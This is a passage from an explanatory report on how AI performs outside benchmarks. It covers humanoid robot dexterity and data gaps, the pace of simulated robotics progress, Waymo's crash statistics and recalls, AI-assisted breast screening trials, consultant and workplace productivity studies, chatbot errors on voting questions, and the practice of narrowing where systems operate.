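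No policy completed any of five tasks on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. People had recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by operating the same robot through a virtual-reality headset. The robot's body was evidently capable of the tasks, so the policies lacked the skill to control it.

In another part of the trial, staff at 124 sites made up tasks using whatever was at hand, and the policies got no extra training for them. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. Success fell from 30.7% on tasks that staff rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4% on those they rated 9 or 10. So within physical work, robots do tend to fail more often at tasks people consider harder, although the staff may have given higher ratings after watching the robots fail.

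The best policy in the table, π0.5, averaged 84% on tasks it had practised and at most 13% on the improvised ones. Unfamiliarity probably explains much of that drop, but the improvised tasks may also have been harder.

Simulation allows a cleaner comparison, because a program can change the scene while keeping the task the same. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) includes results for 69 pairs of tasks, with and without a randomised scene. The randomised version was harder in every pair. On one benchmark, the typical change would take a policy from 50% success to 8%. The robot and the job were the same in both versions, so most of that drop must come from variety. Sunday's folding trials support this explanation, since more varied training data removed nearly all the trouble with unfamiliar conditions.

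### What makes handling objects difficult

Robots need less precision to move without contact than to handle objects. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. Contact also makes forces change abruptly. A robot finger 1 mm from a glass exerts no force on it, but a stiff finger commanded to move 1 mm too far may break it.

Friction adds a quantity that a camera can't measure directly. If two fingers press on opposite sides of a glass, each with force N, the glass stays up when

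2μN ≥ W

where W is its weight and μ is how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. When μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with 3 newtons. If soapy water lowers μ to 0.2, each has to press with 7.5. A robot could always press hard, but then it would crush paper cups.

People rely on touch for delicate jobs. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which detect the first tiny slips, and people tighten their grip before they notice the slip. In a demonstration by the physiologist Roland Johansson, a volunteer with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to pick up and strike a match, although she could see normally. Touch isn't essential for every delicate job, since Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a key without force sensors.

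Some of the information a robot needs may also be hidden from view, such as what the back of a crumpled shirt looks like, how full a carton is or whether a drawer is locked. People often find out by gently pushing or lifting the object, but a policy trained only to copy smooth, successful demonstrations may never have learned to do that.

Copying also lets mistakes build up over long tasks. A small mistake puts the robot in a position slightly different from any in its demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that, in the worst case, the total error of a policy learned only by copying grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. Practice on the robot itself helps because it trains the policy on the situations its own mistakes create.

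### The missing record of movement

Physical Intelligence argues that Moravec's paradox comes from a scarcity of data. People don't post instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it and nobody could put it into words. Polanyi's paradox therefore applies to training data as well as to written rules.

In 2025, the roboticist Ken Goldberg calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the difference between that and the available robot data the "100,000-year data gap". Later that year, the startup Generalist AI said it had collected 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of robot data. According to Stanford HAI, another company, AgiBot, runs about 100 remote-controlled humanoids for up to 17 hours a day. At that rate, the fleet would need roughly 1,400 years to record 100,000 years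 of movement.

These calculations count an hour of reading as equal to an hour of movement, but nobody knows how the two really compare. Robots may also need far less than 100,000 years of data to be useful. After its general training, Physical Intelligence's model could learn most new chores from less than about one working day of recordings.

The data explanation fits the results of general-purpose language models less well. Nguyen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 control robots in the improvised tasks. In 901 direct comparisons with the specialised policies, the language models made more progress 394 times and less progress 265 times. Yang and colleagues describe such models as having no robot training. If the only obstacle were a lack of recorded movement, the language models should have done much worse than policies trained on thousands of hours of it.

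Robots seem to face different obstacles in open-ended chores and precise movements. Yang and colleagues found that language models scored 12 points higher on open-ended tasks than their overall ability would predict, but 7 points lower on precise tasks and 9 points lower on long ones. The study covered only three models, so this is suggestive at best. Still, knowledge from text would plausibly help a robot work out what "tidy the table" means but do little to help it get a pen into a holder.

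### How fast robots are improving

Yang and colleagues combined 395,092 trials of 44 systems, released between 2022 and 2026, on four simulated benchmarks. They used a version of the Rasch model to put every system and task on one scale, linking the benchmarks through systems tested on more than one. On average, a system had twice the odds of success on any given task as one released 8.5 months earlier. Doubling the odds raises a 50% success rate to 67%, or a 90% rate to 95%.

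Progress has been much faster since June 2026. The best system's odds of success have doubled about every two months, ten times the earlier pace. That estimate covers less than half a year, and Yang and colleagues chose June as the turning point after seeing the results. But the raw scores also jumped. On one benchmark with randomised scenes, the best score stayed at 46% for over a year, then rose to 76% between August and October. On RoboDojo, the hardest of the four, the best specialised policy rose from 21% to 42% in four months. In November Anthropic reported 65% for Claude Fable 5.2.

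All of these are simulations, where contact is simpler than in a real kitchen. Yang and colleagues propose adding real-robot tests to the scale to find out whether the progress carries over. In RoboColosseum's trials on real robots, the systems failed at most improvised tasks. Those systems included GPT-6 Astra, which ranks sixth of the 44 in simulation.

### Whether dexterity will lag for long

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already had good ways to record sound and pictures. There is no comparable way to record touch, and a video of a hand doesn't show how hard it is pressing. On this view, even millions of hours of video would leave out much of what a robot needs to learn. Brooks has since predicted that the hands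 of robots in practical use will remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036.

In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan calls this kind of reassurance "false comfort" because computer vision improved so suddenly. But he expects any breakthrough in robotics to take years to spread, just as electric power took about 40 years to replace steam in factories. That delay would give workers time to adapt even if the forecasters were wrong.

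The comparison with vision is imperfect because robot companies have to make most of their recordings themselves. Vision researchers only had to collect and label the millions of photographs that people had already put online by 2012. But robot companies are now paying to make recordings, and a robot that works tolerably well can record more data while it earns money, so a shortage of data is a poor reason to expect decades of delay. Brooks's argument is strongest for work that depends on fine touch, such as repairing a watch or finding a vein. For simpler jobs such as clearing a table, robots' hands are already good enough when a person controls them, and better control could come as suddenly as better vision did.

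## Systems in public use: driving, medicine and office work

A driverless taxi is a robot too, but it doesn't have to handle objects, which household robots have trouble doing. Hospitals and offices also use AI every day. Records from these services show how machines perform outside tests.

Service records include events too rare to show up in most tests. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a situation that arises once in a million miles about once every 83 years. By October 2025, the driverless taxis run by Alphabet's company Waymo were covering about two million miles a week, so the fleet would have met the same situation about twice a week. That month NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus. The agency concluded, partly from the fleet's mileage, that similar incidents had probably happened before.

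Mistakes in service can also injure people, and the staff, maps and checks that keep the machine working safely cost money. Benchmark scores usually leave out both the injuries and the expense. But a service is not a controlled comparison, because the operator decides where and when the machine works, and people often step in when it gets stuck. A good record could be due to the machine, easy conditions or human help.

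### Crash rates

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
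| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, a standard 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are too rare to compare separately, because the US average of roughly one road death per 80 million miles would mean only three or four over this distance.

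To get a comparable human crash rate, Waymo used police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties it serves, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer.

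The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although people crash more late at night, and none of these cities gets much snow. The human drivers also include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, many of them in older cars. Sober, attentive drivers would do better, but nobody records how many miles they drive. The figures are therefore good evidence that replacing average human driving with Waymo's would prevent injuries, but not that its software drives better than a careful taxi driver.

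The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 on record. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 68% fewer per mile than people. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

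IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A company with a poor record has little reason to start publishing, so Waymo's results may not be typical of driverless cars.

Part of the advantage of Waymo's cars over human drivers is probably consistency, which also helped simple formulas outperform clinicians. At the human rate, the cars would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. A driver who looks away for two seconds can miss a red light at an intersection. Software doesn't get distracted in this way, but it can do much less about an inattentive driver behind it.

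### Where driverless cars still fail

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's software is also designed to keep its cars from blocking buses. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo received 12 citations for this and updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025.

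Another case in Austin is harder to score. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus one morning in January. The software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had stopped the car correctly, and the remote worker made the mistake. A safety record that counts every mile driven under remote assistance as the machine's will sometimes count a person's error as the machine's too.

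Waymo's software has still had faults. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus violations came after the fix meant to prevent them.

Roadworks have repeatedly caused problems for Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

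*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November, and the company then stopped using freeways everywhere. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company operates in 15 US cities and must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to the state's freeways.

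Two other failures involved conditions that can change in seconds. In one, a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something briefly blocked the officer from view, and there was a collision. In the other, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed, but kept going.

At least some of these failures came from misjudging which of several considerations mattered most, rather than from poor vision. The software had detected the flood, and the cars had stopped for the school buses. Judging what matters most often takes common sense. Most adults know that a row of cones outweighs almost any ordinary reason to change lanes, even if nobody has ever told them so.

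The failures also come in groups, because every car runs much the same software. Seven human drivers are unlikely to independently drive through the same cones on the same day. But shared software can also be changed quickly. Waymo put new restrictions on all 3,791 of its affected cars on the day of the flood incident, and retraining that many human drivers would take much longer.

Waymo's safety figures leave out freeways and count only crashes, so none of the closed-lane incidents would lower them. The cars can have an excellent crash record and still fail in situations that most drivers find easy.

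### Breast screening with and without AI

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial comparing this practice with AI-supported screening. In the trial, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the usual two readings (*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, The ASCO Post).

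According to Lund University, the software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. It can't show whether the software alone is better than a radiologist.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches:

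S = D / (D + I)

where D is the number of cancers found at screening and I is the number diagnosed before the next screening, known as interval cancers. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. HealthDay (2026) gives the interval cancer rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. That difference of about 12% could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that AI support was no worse.

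Solving the formula for D gives about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next round (interval cancers). Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have turned up at a later screening or never caused harm. But the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer large ones, so some of the earlier diagnoses probably mattered.

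An earlier Danish study did test software alone. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) ran an AI system on 249,402 past screenings and compared it with the first radiologist to read each scan. The researchers set the system's threshold so that its overall sensitivity matched the radiologists'. It found almost the same number of cancers, but not the same ones:

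| | First radiologist | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening had detected | 1,252 | 1,166 |
| Cancers diagnosed later | 39 | 126 |
| Total | 1,291 | 1,292 |
| Specificity | 97.7% | 97.5% |

The top row is biased towards the radiologists, because a cancer counted as detected at screening only if radiologists had found it at the time. The radiologists and the AI made different mistakes, which helps to explain why a radiologist with AI can do better than either alone.

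A laboratory test can give a misleading idea of how radiologists and AI work together. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists working under test conditions reread 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer.

| Same 758 scans | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test without AI | 81% | 67% |
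| Test with AI | 75% | 86% |

The test is weak evidence that AI makes radiologists miss cancers, because the test itself changed how they worked. Half of the scans showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 at an ordinary screening, and radiologists flagged far more scans than usual. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, so it probably drew the radiologists back towards their usual habits. The Swedish trial avoided this problem because its radiologists were doing their normal job.

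### Why hospitals still need radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which it took up 36% of radiologists' time. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients, supervise scans and carry out procedures. Another reason is that hospitals and regulators usually want a named doctor to be responsible for the result.

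Hospitals can also use the time that AI saves to do more screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews the Swedish trial's interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which AI support reduced the number of readings by 44% and false alarms were equally common with and without it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that programmes are already short of radiologists and that guidelines now also recommend screening women in their late forties and early seventies. If a programme that invites women aged 50 to 69 added five years at each end, it would have about 50% more scans, so 44% fewer readings per scan would leave total readings only 16% lower.

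This doesn't guarantee that demand will stay high. If regulators allowed software to clear low-risk scans on its own, hospitals would need people to read many fewer scans. The Swedish trial didn't test that arrangement.

### Consultants who couldn't see the boundary

The best-known experiment on office work popularised the word "jagged" for AI's uneven abilities. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work either with GPT-4 or without AI. Some of the consultants had to invent and market a new shoe, which the researchers expected to be within the model's ability. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the work, worked 25% faster and received quality scores more than 40% higher than those without it.

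The other consultants had to recommend which of its brands a company should invest in. The researchers had designed this case to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet seemed complete but pointed to the wrong brand, which consultants could discover by reading the interview notes carefully. Without AI, 84% of consultants got the right answer. With it, 70% did, and only 60% of those who had also had a short training session on using the model. Graders preferred the written advice of consultants who had used AI, even when the conclusion was wrong.

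Both cases looked like ordinary consulting work, and the consultants had no reliable way to tell that one was beyond the model. Models have improved greatly since then, so the brand case is no longer a good guide to what they can't do. But users can still find it hard to tell which tasks are beyond a model.

Later studies in real workplaces found smaller gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-service agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and new staff improved the most. In a randomised trial of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues found that those who used an AI tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers detected no change in the number or kind of tasks people did.

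In early 2025, METR had 16 programmers complete 246 jobs on mature software projects whose code they knew well, with each job randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The jobs took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had saved them time. The tools of early 2025 are badly out of date, but the result shows that users' own impressions can be unreliable.

Two hours a week is about 5% of a full-time job, far less than the gain on the shoe task. The most likely reason is that real jobs mix tasks a model does well with meetings, decisions and waiting for other people. Companies also choose where to introduce AI, and customer service suits it unusually well because many customers have the same problems. Similar selection affects scores on tests such as GDPval.

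### Voters' questions

Before the US elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, described in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026). In October, 14% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the ordinary website.

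These questions need almost no reasoning. A clerk in the right county office could answer most of them immediately, while few people could follow the proofs that models produced that autumn. But voting rules differ from place to place and change between elections. A model's training text may describe a county's old deadline many times and the new one once or not at all. Searching the web helps only if the model finds the current page for the right place.

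That fits the data explanation if "data" means current information about one county rather than the total amount of text. It also fits experiments in which a familiar answer replaced the correct one. But the test had no human baseline, and friends and relatives also give people wrong polling hours, so it can't show whether voters would have been better informed without a chatbot.

### Narrowing the task

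Operators of these systems often deal with a machine's weaknesses by using it in fewer situations. Engineers call the conditions in which a driverless car may operate its operational design domain. In California, a map from the state's utilities commission (CPUC) shows where Waymo may run its service. After the flood incident, the company excluded times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also describes a power to close an area to driverless cars during an emergency.

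Utah is doing something similar with prescriptions. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews the next 400 after they are issued and then checks a weekly sample. Choosing an acne cream from a list is much closer to a closed task than the open-ended work of treating illness in general, and a bad choice is unlikely to do serious harm.

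Narrowing a task makes it easier for a machine and can also exclude cases the machine would get wrong. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* argues that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. Suppose system A gets 90% of cases right, and all its failures fall in a recognisable tenth of the work. A company can give that tenth to people and let A do the rest unchecked. System B gets 95% right, but its failures are scattered, so if the company can't tolerate errors, someone has to check everything B does.

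These services may succeed mainly because of narrowing or mainly because of the machine's general ability. Some comparisons favour narrowing, because ability was roughly constant and would have been a poor guide to the results. Waymo's cars had a good record on city streets but repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes during the same period. GPT-4 improved consultants' work on one case and harmed it on another. Chatbots built on some of the world's most capable models gave voters wrong deadlines, and nobody had restricted them to a checked list of answers.

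But a narrow task doesn't guarantee success either. The simulated household contest was limited to 50 known chores, and even the winning program usually failed to finish them. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, also ran its cars in mapped parts of San Francisco. In October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later closed the service. The failure was only partly technical, because Cruise's managers also lost regulators' trust by withholding details of the accident.

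Waymo's rate of airbag crashes roughly halved as the company expanded into Atlanta and drove far more miles elsewhere, which suggests that its safety does not depend mainly on a small, easy territory. An example in Waymo's explanation of its methods gives 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The company's figures to June 2026 imply about 79 in all, so there were roughly 45 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.22 per million. Easier streets are unlikely to explain the drop, because the human crash rate Waymo used for comparison hardly changed. Better software and equipment probably explain it, and they took time to develop. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, as Narayanan notes in his essay for AI as Normal Technology.

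Narrowing therefore explains where a system can work at its current ability, and its limits can widen as that ability improves. Those limits are probably more useful than overall ability for predicting whether a service will succeed next year. A forecast based on overall ability would have missed Waymo's trouble on freeways, while one based on operating limits would at least have identified freeways as new to its cars.

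Narrowing a system's use also works only if people can recognise the difficult cases in advance. Waymo can avoid flood-prone roads when heavy rain is likely. School buses run at known times, so Austin's school district could ask Waymo to stop driving during those hours, and NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so. But nobody can map in advance where a passing vehicle will hide a police officer from view, and the consultants had no list of cases in which to ignore GPT-4.
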